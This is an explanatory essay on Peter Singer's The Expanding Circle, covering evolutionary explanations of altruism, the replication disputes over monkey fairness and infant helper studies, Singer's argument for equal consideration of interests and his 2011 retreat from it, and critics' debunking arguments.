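# Peter Singer's The Expanding Circle and its argument about reason and moral concern

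## How evolution produces altruism, and what that can tell us about ethics

Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) is a book about where ethics comes from and how far moral concern should reach. Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, argues that humans inherited a tendency to help relatives and partners from earlier social animals, and that the ability to reason then led them to extend their concern to strangers, foreigners and eventually every being that can feel. Farrar, Straus and Giroux first published the book in New York. Princeton University Press reissued it in 2011 with a new preface and an afterword, in which Singer reviews thirty years of research and revises part of his view. The image in the title comes from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, whose history of European morals supplies the epigraph. Lecky describes a circle of benevolent feelings that at first includes only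 the family, then expands to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals.

The book is a response to the Harvard zoologist E. O. Wilson, whose *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* (1975) named the study of the biological basis of social behaviour, now called "evolutionary psychology" when applied to humans. In the last chapter, Wilson suggested that it might be time to take ethics away from philosophers for a while and "biologicize" it. Most philosophers thought this too absurd to deserve a reply. Singer agreed that the biological approach often involved crude errors, and he found its account of ethics incomplete, but he thought it could help explain how ethics began.

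### Why altruists survive

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it benefits others at some cost to the animal itself, whatever the motive. A blackbird that calls when a hawk flies over warns the flock but makes itself easier to find. A wolf that has beaten a rival lets it go when it exposes its throat. It is hard to see how such behaviour lasts. Suppose that some wolves have genes that inhibit them from killing a beaten rival and others do not. An inhibited wolf that loses to a killer dies, and its genes die with it, but a killer that loses to an inhibited wolf survives and may breed. Over many fights, the killers ought to replace the inhibited wolves. Restraint's benefit to the species cannot explain why it lasts, because species appear and die out far too slowly for selection among them to offset selection among the individuals within each one. Darwin saw the same difficulty in humans,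 because the bravest men, always willing to go to the front, would on average die in larger numbers and leave fewer children.

Part of the solution is kin altruism, an evolved tendency to help relatives, who are likely to carry copies of the same genes. A parent shares half its genes with each child, and on average half with each full sibling. The fraction falls to a quarter for nieces and nephews and an eighth for first cousins. So risking one's life does no harm to the prospects of one's genes, Singer calculates, if it removes a similar risk to two of one's children, four nieces or eight first cousins. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had stated the general condition in 1964. A gene for helping spreads when

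*rb > c*

where *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene from a recent common ancestor. Singer's numbers are the break-even points of this rule, since 2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4 and 8 × 1/8 all equal 1. With one more child, niece or cousin in danger, selection favours the sacrifice.

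The theory implies only that animals, without doing this sum, will behave roughly as if they knew who their relatives were, and often they do not manage even that. Still, the theory accounts for some odd facts. Adult zebras defend any calf in the herd and wildebeest do not, perhaps because zebras live in family groups while wildebeest mix freely. A male langur monkey that takes over a group of females kills the infants his predecessor fathered.

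Kinship cannot explain why unrelated monkeys pick parasites off each other. Singer turns here to reciprocal altruism, a tendency to help those who are likely to help in return, and illustrates it with an example from the biologist Robert Trivers (p. 16 of the 2011 edition). A drowning stranger has a 50 percent chance of dying without help. If a passer-by jumps in, she will live, except in the 5 percent of cases in which both drown. Taken alone, the rescue exposes the passer-by to a 5 percent risk with no benefit. But if the passer-by will one day be drowning too, and the woman will then jump in, the passer-by faces two 5 percent risks, one as rescuer and one as the person in the water. Together they amount to a 9.75 percent chance of dying (1 − 0.95 × 0.95), instead of the 50 percent chance the passer-by would face without help.

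The bargain benefits the rescuer only under two fairly strong assumptions. The first is that the rescuer will need rescuing too. On the same figures, even a rescuer sure of being rescued in return would improve the odds of staying alive only if the chance of someday needing rescue were above about 11 percent. The second is that someone will return the favour, but a person who accepts rescue and never gives it does better than one who reciprocates.

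Singer borrows a model from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* to show when cheating stops being an advantage. "Cheats" take help and give none. "Grudgers" help everyone except those who have refused to help them. A single grudger among cheats helps one after another and gets nothing back, so the cheats prosper. As grudgers become more numerous, each gets help in return more often and the cheats find fewer victims. Above some critical number, grudgers do better than cheats. The model fits the animals in which reciprocity is clearest, such as wolves, dolphins, baboons and chimpanzees, which can recognise individuals and live long enough in stable groups to meet again. It explains why reciprocity lasts once it is common, but not how the first few grudgers survived.

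To explain altruism towards a whole group, Singer allows a small role to selection between groups, following an argument by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. The example is of monkeys living in groups separated by fast rivers. In one group, perhaps because its members are closely related, many monkeys groom others and return the favour. They stay healthy while parasites kill off the neighbouring groups, and in a dry summer some of them cross the river and settle the empty land. The advantage lasts only as long as the group keeps to itself, because selfish newcomers would accept grooming, offer none, and outbreed their hosts. Altruism towards the group therefore works best when combined with hostility to outsiders, which is common among animals. Ants, chickens and rats attack strangers of their own species, and in experiments on rhesus monkeys the arrival of one unfamiliar monkey caused more aggression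 than crowding or a cut in food. Singer admits that the resident monkeys may simply have been guarding their food. If this account is right, the process that made early humans generous within their group also made them suspicious of outsiders, and any later widening of concern has had to work against that suspicion.

Evolved kindness need not be selfish calculation, as Singer illustrates with two early humans who meet a sabertooth cat. If both run, the cat catches and kills one of them. If both fight, they win nine times out of ten, and the tenth time the cat kills one of them. If one runs and the other fights, the runner escapes and the fighter dies. A selfish hunter will run whatever his partner does, because running raises his chance of survival from zero to 50 percent if the partner runs, and from 95 to 100 percent if the partner fights. Two selfish hunters will therefore both run, and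 each has a 50 percent chance of dying. Two hunters who care about each other will both fight, which reduces the risk to 5 percent each. The case has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Evolution could thus favour real concern for others, provided that those who feel it can spot and avoid people who only pretend to.

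### Fairness in monkeys and infants

If ethics grew out of tendencies like these, traces of them might appear in other primates and in children too young to have learned any rules. The 2011 afterword reports evidence of both kinds, but both have since been questioned.

The primatologist Frans de Waal watched a chimpanzee named Puist help another, Luit, fight off an attacker. When the same attacker later turned on Puist, Luit did nothing, and afterwards Puist flew at Luit in a fury. Better-known evidence than this single observation comes from an experiment that Sarah Brosnan and de Waal published in 2003, in which capuchin monkeys traded tokens for food. A monkey given cucumber while its neighbour got a grape would often refuse the cucumber, throw it at the experimenter or stop trading. To Singer, the monkeys seemed to prefer no reward to unfair treatment.

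The original experiment had only five monkeys. A simpler explanation for the refusals is that cucumber disappoints an animal that has just seen a grape, whoever gets the grape. Ritov, Völter and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), using the raw data from 23 studies, which covered 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. Animals did not refuse food significantly more often when a partner got something better. They did refuse more often when a better food was on show, and once the analysis allowed for this, what the partner got had almost no further effect. The evidence on capuchins is weaker than the title suggests. The data covered just 43 of them, neither effect was statistically significant, and the margins of error were wide enough to hide a real aversion to unequal treatment. The analysis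 also included only tasks in which an animal accepts or refuses what it gets.

The dispute is still open. Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, maintains that individuals in some other species respond badly when a partner does better. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, found that bonobos refused to take part more often when they were at a disadvantage. Disappointment with the human experimenter could not explain the refusals, though the results of one of the two studies only partly fitted an aversion to inequality. Reciprocity in animals does not depend on such an aversion, since an animal can return favours without comparing its rewards with a neighbour's. But Singer's remark that capuchins would rather go without than accept unfair treatment now looks too confident.

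Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom of Yale University conducted the infant studies. Babies watched a show in which one puppet, the helper, returned a ball to the puppet that had rolled it, and another, the hinderer, ran away with it. Babies as young as five months then chose the helper. At eight months, they preferred a puppet that rewarded the helper to one that punished it, and a puppet that punished the hinderer to one that rewarded it. Singer takes this as evidence against the older view, which he associates with Freud, Piaget and Kohlberg, that morality is a product of upbringing.

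ManyBabies, a collaboration of laboratories that repeat well-known infant experiments on a large scale, reran the 2007 experiment that produced the first result in this line of research. In the original, infants preferred a character that helped another climb a hill over one that got in its way. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, in the analysis. Of those, 49.34 percent preferred the helper, about what chance would produce.

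A sample of that size would have detected an effect much smaller than the original one. But *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), a comment from inside the project, offers two possible explanations. The early results may have been false positives, or the new version may have failed to bring out a preference that exists, for instance because the events went by too fast. Despite the large sample, all the infants saw the same set of films. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* notes that these films showed digital characters, whereas babies in earlier studies had watched live puppets. The project also did not repeat the ball show or the scenes of reward and punishment. More recent results are mixed too. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants preferred to look at helpers but did not reliably judge characters that behaved inconsistently.

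An inborn liking for helpers is possible, but the case for it is much weaker than it looked in 2011. The evolutionary account can survive without it. Evolved dispositions may not appear until after the first year of life, and the theory of reciprocity requires only that people come to resent cheats at some point, which they plainly do.

### Singer's reply to Wilson

Wilson thought that if biology could explain how ethics began, much more would follow. One of his modest claims is that biology can reveal consequences of our actions that philosophers have overlooked. Singer accepts this but thinks it changes little. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness and misery they cause, will revise particular decisions when they learn new facts, but no fact about genes bears on whether happiness is what matters.

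Wilson's more ambitious claim was that science could discover "ethical premises inherent in man's biological nature". In his leading example, he argues that the survival of the common human gene pool is a cardinal value because each person's DNA comes from a vast number of ancestors and will disperse among a vast number of descendants. Singer observes that the conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks. Adding the premise that we ought not to endanger the long-term survival of our genes would make the argument valid, but Wilson gives no reason to accept it. Someone might care deeply about her grandchildren but not at all about where her DNA will be in three thousand years.

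This rests on David Hume's point that a statement about what is the case does not by itself yield a statement about what ought to be. Singer defends the point by considering how we make choices. Values have to give us reasons to act, and facts alone do not. (In 1981 he took this to mean that a value must motivate whoever holds it, a link he loosened in 2011.) He imagines having five hundred dollars that could pay for irrigation and medical care in Valod, a poor district of India, or for a family holiday. He then learns that evolution has probably given him genes that dispose him to favour his own children over strangers. Learning this does not settle what he will do, because, as he puts it, "I, and not my genes, am making the decision."

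A sociobiologist will object that this "I" is a biological organism like any other, whose choices have causes in the brain. Singer accepts that choices have causes, but replies that observing a choice is different from making one, and that getting better at observing choices never removes the need to make them. Suppose a theory could predict what anyone exactly like him would do with the money. If someone told him the prediction, he would still have to choose, and he might do the opposite out of irritation at being so predictable. A second prediction could account for the irritation, but if he heard that one too, he would again have to choose. A prediction about oneself is just one more fact to consider. The argument does not depend on free will in any mysterious sense, and it seems sound. It shows that explaining ethics cannot replace deciding what to do, but it doesn't settle whether the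 explanation should make us doubt some of the things we already believe.

### Explaining a moral intuition away

Singer thinks that learning where our moral intuitions came from should affect how far we trust them, an idea he takes from Wilson. Most moral argument tests one belief against another, so our deepest intuitions escape scrutiny. The scientific study of their origins stands outside ethics and gives us a basis for criticising them. His main example, on page 71, is the belief that we should put "our own" first, which nearly every society has held. Once we know that kin selection would have led people to believe this whether or not it was true, their agreement is no longer much evidence that it is a self-evident truth. Philosophers now call this a debunking explanation, an account of why people hold a moral belief that weakens the case for thinking it true. It does not prove the belief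 false. Partiality towards one's family might still be defensible on other grounds, and Singer himself notes that families look after children and the sick better than an impersonal bureaucracy would. But in his view, biology can never justify a belief by showing that it is natural.

The method could discredit too much. If every moral belief has a biological or cultural explanation, all of them are equally suspect, and since we still have to act on something, we might as well keep the ones we had. Singer recognizes that debunking is useful to him only if at least one principle comes from reason. He proposes the principle that similar interests count equally, whoever has them.

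In the afterword, Singer finds support for this approach in the work of the psychologist Joshua Greene, who studied two cases that philosophers had argued over for decades. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, you are on a footbridge, and the only way to save the five is to push a stranger with a heavy backpack into the trolley's path. Most people say that you should throw the switch but should not push the stranger. The difference is hard to explain by saying that pushing uses the stranger as a means, because most people still approve of throwing the switch when it sends the trolley round a loop on which a man's body will stop it, and that man is also used as a means.

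Greene suspected that emotion explained the difference. He and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered both kinds of dilemma, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was "personal", like a push. The minority who approved of pushing showed more activity in areas associated with reasoning. Singer's explanation is that for most of human history people could hurt each other only at close quarters, by hitting, strangling or shoving, so we evolved a quick revulsion to that kind of violence but not to throwing a switch. He asks why it should matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

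The philosopher Selim Berker attacked this line of argument in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), which the afterword cites only in its footnotes. Berker questioned how well Greene's data supported the theory. His deeper objection, which would stand even if the data were perfect, was that the argument depends on the judgement that physical closeness makes no moral difference. He argued that people reach this judgement by thinking about cases, as philosophers always have, and that the brain scans contribute nothing to it.

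Singer concedes in advance that Greene's results cannot prove any moral view right or wrong without a moral premise. He claims only that they cast doubt on the supposed self-evidence of the footbridge intuition and shift the burden of argument to those who would let the five die. That is fair to someone who defends the intuition merely by reporting it. But someone who thinks there is a real difference between pushing a man to his death and diverting a danger will say that both sides share the burden, since "five deaths are worse than one" looks like an intuition too. Singer replies that natural selection is unlikely to have produced that intuition, because selection does not work for the good of the species and gave us no general love of mankind. If people still believe that a stranger's death counts for as much as any other, the belief must have come from somewhere else.

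## From justifying oneself to others to equal concern for all

In chapter 4, Singer attributes the belief to reasoning. People who live together have to justify their actions to one another, and he argues that this practice eventually leads to equal concern for everyone.

### The escalator

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that rises out of sight (p. 88). People who step onto it do not decide how far it will take them. His example is the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who came across a copy of Euclid's geometry open at the 47th theorem. Hobbes read the conclusion and swore that it was impossible. The proof relied on an earlier theorem, so he read that one, and kept working backwards until he reached axioms he could not reject.

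Counting had a similar history. Baboons reportedly stay away from a thicket if four hunters have gone in and only three have come out, but they lose track of larger numbers. Early humans who could count better had an advantage. Sharing nuts then led them to division, and nuts that would not divide evenly led them to fractions. Measuring land led to geometry, and eventually to irrational numbers such as √2, which nobody needs for survival. Natural selection helps explain why humans can count, but the later mathematics follows from the logic of numbers.

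Singer suggests that ethics developed in the same way. He admits this is speculation, since "ideas leave no fossils". An obvious weakness of the comparison is that ethics may have no axioms that everyone must accept. Hobbes tried to reason about politics as Euclid had about geometry, and found it much harder.

### A reason the group can accept

A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without explaining herself. But if a woman says that she may take the nuts other members of her tribe have gathered, and that no one may take hers, the others can ask her what the difference is (p. 93). Replying that she gains in one case and loses in the other gives them no reason to agree. She needs a disinterested justification, which is one that does not depend on her own benefit.

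She might say that great warriors deserve a bigger share. Anyone who fights as well as she does would then get the same share, and she would get less if her skills declined. Even if she favours warriors only because she is one, as a cynic will say, she has committed herself to a principle that could count against her. But the demand for a reason doesn't require much. The warrior principle meets it by applying one standard to everybody, yet still gives the gatherers fewer nuts.

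Singer concedes that the dispute is artificial, because early humans probably followed custom without much questioning. Custom already involves some reasoning, since people have to decide whether a new case falls under an old rule, as English judges do with precedents. People begin to question the customs themselves once they can see them from outside. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and they refused at any price. He then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, what would persuade them to burn the bodies, and they were just as horrified. The fact that customs differ does not show that everyone should follow the customs of their own society, though some people draw that conclusion. Socrates looked for reasons instead. He asked whether, if justice means paying what you owe, you should return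 a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad.

### Weighing everyone's interests

Singer then goes well beyond what the tribe demanded of the woman with the nuts. He extends disinterestedness into the principle of equal consideration of interests, under which similar interests count equally. To apply it, he borrows a test from the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, in which you imagine living the lives of everyone your decision affects and ask which decision you would then prefer.

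Suppose Singer has arranged to have dinner with three friends when his father phones to say he is ill in bed (p. 101). Singer gives no figures, but invented ones can show how to weigh everyone's wishes. Say each friend's wish for the dinner has a strength of 2, Singer's own has a strength of 3, and his father's wish for a visit has a strength of 15. The dinner totals 3 × 2 + 3 = 9, against 15 for the visit, so Singer ought to visit his father. If his father's wish had a strength of only 8, Singer ought to go to the dinner. The family tie has no weight of its own, so a sick neighbour who wanted company just as much would have the same claim.

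### Eliminating egoism and fixed rules

A group could adopt many other disinterested principles, and Singer tries to eliminate them, beginning with egoism. Others would never accept "everyone should serve Peter Singer's interests", but "everyone should pursue their own interests" applies to all alike. A follower of Adam Smith might recommend it because competition makes everyone better off. In that case the real standard is the good of all, and egoism is only a means to it. Someone else might recommend egoism whatever the consequences. That position is consistent, but it could be disastrous for every member of the group, so they would have little reason to accept it.

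The egoist may reply that egoism is simply right. Singer thinks this could mean two things. It could express the egoist's own preference, which should then count along with everyone else's and cannot settle the matter alone. Or it could mean that egoism is true regardless of what anyone wants. Singer finds such truths mysterious, for a reason he takes from J. L. Mackie. Values give people reasons to act, and it is hard to see how anything could do that if it existed independently of all desires and interests.

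Singer uses the same argument against rules such as "do not lie" and "keep your promises", and against justice and human rights as independent principles. He argues that equal consideration of interests already supports any rule that benefits everyone, and that people who defend other rules are either stating a preference or claiming a mysterious truth. Equal consideration is the one principle left, and Singer thinks it assumes only that we have interests and are rational enough to see that other people's interests matter as much as our own.

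### Can one favour one's own society?

A tribe could be perfectly fair to its own members and still rob outsiders. Its members might even prefer that, since they would gain from it. Singer argues that people who reason cannot stop there, because they would have to hold two propositions that conflict (pp. 118–119):

1. If I say that my act is right and yours is wrong, I need a better reason than that mine benefits me, my kin or my village and yours benefits you or yours.
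2. I can say that my act is right and yours is wrong simply because mine benefits my society and yours benefits your society.

The argument works against anyone who asserts the second proposition, but a defender of partiality does not have to assert it. She can say instead that everyone may favour their own society, a principle that applies to all alike. Singer himself describes family duties this way. He writes that ethical systems everywhere recognise special obligations to kin, but treat my obligations to my relatives as no more important than yours to your relatives. If this is consistent for families, it is also consistent for nations.

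Singer could object that favouring one's own society has terrible results, such as rich countries living in luxury while others face famine, but this objection already assumes that outsiders' interests count as much as insiders'. He could also ask, as he did about egoism, whether the principle that everyone may favour their own society is a preference or a mysterious truth. Consistency alone does not require people who are fair within their group to have equal concern for everyone, so his case depends on his argument for eliminating rival principles.

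### Godwin's burning building

Equal concern has consequences that many people find repellent. The eighteenth-century anarchist William Godwin imagined a fire in which you can save only Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, whose books bring wisdom and joy to thousands, or his valet, who is your father. Godwin said that you should save Fénelon, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my". After the cleric Samuel Parr denounced his doctrines, Godwin conceded that we would hardly blame a man for saving his father, because love of a parent leads to many good actions and is a sign of good character. But he still thought it would be better to save Fénelon.

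Singer defends Godwin by separating the question of what I ought to do from the question of what code our society should teach (p. 152). On his view, I ought to save Fénelon, and to give to people in a famine until my family and I are sacrificing about as much as they gain. But a code has to suit people as they are. Singer compares a code based on impartial reason alone to the work of early town planners, who replaced untidy districts with tower blocks, lawns and freeways and found that they had made sterile cities. Simple rules are easier to teach to children, most people can live up to them, and they leave less room for bending a calculation in one's own favour. A good code will also encourage family loyalty because of the care that families provide.

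This explains why a society should want people to love their parents, but it makes a parent's special claim depend entirely on the benefits of encouraging that love. In Singer's account, a woman does not owe her father something merely because he is her father.

Singer also distinguishes what is right from what people may openly recommend, a distinction he takes from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Singer suggests that it may be right for a professor to give a depressed student a better grade than the work deserves, so that he doesn't abandon his studies. But professors cannot advocate this publicly, because the grade will cheer the student up only if he believes he earned it. Singer notes that this applies to him, since he grades essays and has made the suggestion in print.

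### Why Singer gave up the argument

In the 2011 afterword, Singer writes that his elimination argument fails (p. 199) because the objection he made to every rival also applies to equal consideration. It is a fact that my interests are one set among many, but it is a value judgement that they are *no more important* than anyone else's. If value judgements cannot be true, this one is just another preference, and we have no basis for saying that we ought to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

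He found a second gap. A woman may agree that her interests matter no more than other people's and still refuse to judge actions by adding up everyone's interests. She may think it always wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley, even if she is one of the people who will die unless he is pushed. She is not favouring herself, and she applies the rule to everyone. Singer had tried for years to defend Hare's related argument that the requirement to apply one's moral judgements to everyone leads to a form of utilitarianism, but he gave that up too.

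The 1981 book called impartiality "eternal and universal", but it also rejected any objective moral reality and tried to do without one. By 2011 Singer thought that this could lead only to scepticism, with each person drawing conclusions from his or her own desires. He was unwilling to accept that, so he reconsidered whether some moral claims are true. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2011) gets this change nearly backwards when it interprets the afterword as a reluctant loss of confidence in Singer's earlier Platonism, the belief in eternal moral truths.

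He took his examples from Sidgwick, who thought that a few moral principles were true in much the same way as the axioms of mathematics:

- **Fairness:** if an act is right for me and wrong for you, our cases must differ in some way besides our being different people.
- **Prudence:** I should be equally concerned about all parts of my conscious life, whether present or future.
- **Universal good:** I am bound to care about another person's good as much as my own, unless it is smaller, or I am less sure of knowing or achieving it.

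The woman with the nuts violates the axiom of fairness, since she can point to no other difference between her case and everyone else's, but the principle that everyone may favour their own society is consistent with it. Only the axiom of universal good rules out that principle, and accepting this axiom means assuming the equal concern that Singer had hoped to derive in 1981.

Singer relies on Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) to show that there could be such truths. Parfit points out that if we know an argument is valid and has true premises, we have decisive reason to accept its conclusion. This is not true by definition, and we don't learn it by observation, but without such truths we would have to be sceptics about knowledge as well as ethics. A column on Parfit's book in the Taipei Times (2011) compares seeing that one has a reason to avoid future agony with seeing that one plus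 one equals two.

Singer's own example is a toothache that starts just before a month on an island without dentists. An hour of mild discomfort at the dentist today would prevent weeks of agony. Singer argues that even a man who cares only about the next few hours has a reason to go. If so, people can have reasons that do not motivate them, which removes the difficulty he had taken from Mackie. Singer wonders whether this is a Pyrrhic victory, because people may agree that they have an objective reason to give to Oxfam and still not give. He also accepts that things can matter in a weaker sense without objective truth. In Joseph Noel Walker's interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, he says that people who hate the thought of torture can say that it matters to them and appeal to others who feel the same.

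The toothache example supports prudence but not equal concern, because an egoist can agree that my future pain gives me a reason to act now and still deny that a stranger's pain does.

### Can evolution explain impartiality away?

Sidgwick had faced the same problem. It seemed to him as rational to pursue one's own good as to pursue the good of all, and he called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. In 1981 Singer had left the conflict open. He argued only about what morality a group should adopt, and accepted that an individual could appeal to impartial principles in public and ignore them in private without being inconsistent.

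De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to resolve the conflict in favour of impartiality, and they develop the argument in their 2014 book on Sidgwick. By then Singer had also changed his mind about what to weigh, and no longer thought that a theory based on satisfying preferences improved on Sidgwick's hedonism, which values pleasure and the absence of pain (*The Point of View of the Universe*, review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). A hedonist would decide between the dinner and the sick father by how everyone would feel rather than by what they wanted.

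The 2012 paper answers the philosopher Sharon Street's 2006 argument against the view that there are moral truths independent of our attitudes. Street argues that evolution has strongly influenced what we value. If that influence had no connection to moral truths, our values would match them only by coincidence. The alternative is that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, but Street considers that a poor scientific hypothesis, because the survival value of our moral beliefs is enough to explain why we hold them.

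According to Ben Davies (2015), de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that Street's argument applies to most moral beliefs but not to universal benevolence, because a creature that gave no extra weight to its own survival or its children's would leave fewer descendants. They think we came to believe in benevolence through a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful but also lets us grasp useless truths such as Fermat's last theorem. Street had considered this kind of reply and thought it would be another coincidence if an ability that evolved for other purposes happened to reveal moral truths. De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond that a general ability to reason is more likely to evolve than one that reaches only useful conclusions.

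This argument returns to Singer's image of reason as an escalator. Davies finds its comparison with mathematics unclear at the crucial point, because mathematicians can prove Fermat's theorem from other premises, whereas we are simply meant to see that Sidgwick's axioms are true. Davies adds that, from an objective standpoint, everyone's good might be equally important because nobody's good has any importance.

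Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants for the sake of argument that evolution cannot explain belief in universal benevolence, but argues that the defence still fails. The principle requires us to count everyone's good equally, but doesn't specify what that good is. Singer therefore needs at least the belief that suffering is bad, and hardly any belief is easier to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which leaves no good to count impartially. If we may keep that belief because it still seems true on reflection, people who believe they should favour their own children may keep theirs for the same reason.

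One possible reply is that we know from experience that pain is bad. Kahane answers that introspection shows us what pain is like, but that it is unclear what it would mean to observe its badness as well. The reply is still plausible, but it would rest Singer's ethics partly on feeling pain, rather than on the general ability to reason that was supposed to protect it.

Other critics reject what Kahane grants. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is as open to debunking as prudence. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, points out that all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are speculative accounts of how those beliefs could have arisen. Cofnas offers such an account of benevolence, which should discredit benevolence if speculative accounts are enough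 to discredit partiality.

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with the paper it discusses, Crisp (2025) thinks that egoism can escape debunking at least as well as benevolence can. Evolution should favour concern for relatives with some bias towards oneself, which is neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality. Yet Crisp has moved closer to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. He believes no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the outcome with more happiness when two outcomes are otherwise the same. When they differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better, he is now less sure that "it's me" is a reason at all. But the principle he finds undeniable applies only when other things are equal. It allows rights, desert or loyalty to one's family to outweigh the greater happiness, so it does not require anyone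 to leave their father in the fire.

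## Whether reasoning has widened moral concern in practice

Singer claimed in 1981 that reasoning had led societies to widen their moral concern, and he offered some history to show it. This historical claim is separate from his derivation of equal consideration, because an argument's soundness doesn't determine whether it persuades people. The derivation may fail, as he now thinks it does, but public argument could still have led people to care about foreigners and slaves. Concern may also have widened for other reasons, with philosophers explaining the change afterwards.

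### Foreigners' property and American racism

In many parts of Europe, foreigners once could not inherit property. When a German died owning property in France, the state took it, and in some countries this happened even to people who had only moved from one diocese to another. France's revolutionary National Assembly abolished the rule in 1790 because it conflicted with human brotherhood. Within a few years the Code Napoléon limited the reform to foreigners whose countries gave French citizens the same right. France dropped that condition in 1819. Britain did not give foreigners the same inheritance rights as its own subjects until 1870.

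Singer sees the reform of 1790 as a victory for reasoning, and the Code Napoléon's condition as a temporary delay caused by reciprocal altruism (p. 114). The Assembly did give the kind of reason he would predict. But a government that wants foreign merchants to settle and invest also has a selfish motive for letting them leave their property to their children. The dates suggest that the argument was not enough by itself, since people in London could follow it as well as people in Paris, yet Britain took eighty years longer. Singer accepts that the timing of such changes is largely accidental, and claims only that thinkers will eventually question the limits set by custom and that their gains tend to last.

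Singer's second case comes from *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of race in the United States by the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. Myrdal noticed that white Americans had to defend their racial beliefs in families, in politics and in public debate, and that their critics could always appeal to principles about all human beings, which everyone claimed to accept. People who held both the principles and the prejudice were embarrassed by the conflict. Myrdal thought that the general principles were gaining influence, fastest in the cultural centres and slowest in isolated rural areas.

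Myrdal's account is better evidence than the inheritance laws because he describes how an argument might change a belief, and he did so long before the civil rights movement succeeded. But he also mentions education, mobility and better communication, any of which could weaken a prejudice without much argument. The movement relied on boycotts, marches and lawsuits as well as persuasion.

Singer sees the same tendency in Karl Marx's observation that every new ruling class has to present its own interest as the interest of all. Marx thought this universal language only disguised class interests. Singer answers that the result is the same either way. That may be true, but in answering this way he gives up the claim that reasoning was the cause.

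### Westermarck's rival explanation

Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and anthropologist, was Singer's source for the inheritance laws, but he explained the widening of concern differently. He thought that morality rested on feelings, and that altruistic feelings had spread, without any need for argument, as communities grew from villages into nations and came into contact with the rest of the world.

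Singer agrees that growing communities played a part (p. 135). Groups that hunt together or exchange goods benefit from treating each other fairly, so gratitude and fairness can spread from one group to the next. But he gives two reasons to think that reasoning also contributed.

Thinkers in very different cultures arrived at much the same rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Versions of it appear in the teachings of Rabbi Hillel, Jesus and Confucius, and in the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*. The rule goes beyond reciprocal altruism, which would recommend treating others as they have treated you. Singer thinks this agreement would be puzzling if reason had no role in ethics. But the rule does not specify who the "others" are. Leviticus commands the Israelites to love their neighbours as themselves, and a few chapters later it allows them to keep foreigners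 as slaves for life.

His other reason is evolutionary and resembles his later reply to Street. A broad feeling of benevolence should have died out, because people gave something up for it and got nothing in return, but concern for strangers that comes with the ability to reason could survive, because that ability is so useful. Singer acknowledges that this argument works only if the concern is hard to separate from the ability, since otherwise evolution would have kept the ability and eliminated the concern.

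The argument is weaker than it looks. The changes that Westermarck wanted to explain took centuries, which is a short time for natural selection to remove a trait. Singer also points out in his last chapter that affluent people who give away the price of some records or a trip to Hawaii do not have fewer descendants for it. If generosity has so little effect on reproduction, selection will hardly act against it, whether it comes from reasoning or from feeling. Sympathy is useful too, and it could extend to strangers as a by-product, just as Singer thinks reasoning does.

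### What would make people act on an argument

Blood donation is Singer's clearest example of people helping strangers without reward (p. 133). British donors received no money and no priority if they later needed blood, and they never learned who received their blood. More than a million people gave each year. The social researcher Richard Titmuss asked thousands of them why they had started, and fewer than 2 percent gave a reason that suggested self-interest, such as a belief that giving blood is healthy. Some donors probably described their motives too generously, but the system could hardly have worked if people helped only relatives, members of a small group and those who might repay them.

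Titmuss's figures show that altruism towards strangers exists, but not that reasoning produces it. The donors may have given blood because they felt sorry for people in hospital. The other 94 percent of people in Britain did not give blood, though many of them, as Singer says, could reason at least as well as the donors.

David Hume argued that reason can tell us how to get what we want but cannot make us want anything, so it is "the slave of the passions". If he was right, an argument for helping strangers will move only those who already care about them.

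Singer thinks Hume was partly right to see reason as a tool, but that a tool can change the purposes of the people who use it. Engineers developed the car for transport, and now families go for Sunday drives with no destination. Similarly, people begin to reason impartially because they have to justify themselves to others, and then find that they want to live by their conclusions. They want this because inconsistency makes them uncomfortable. The psychologist Leon Festinger called this discomfort cognitive dissonance and compared it to hunger, because people who feel it try to get rid of it.

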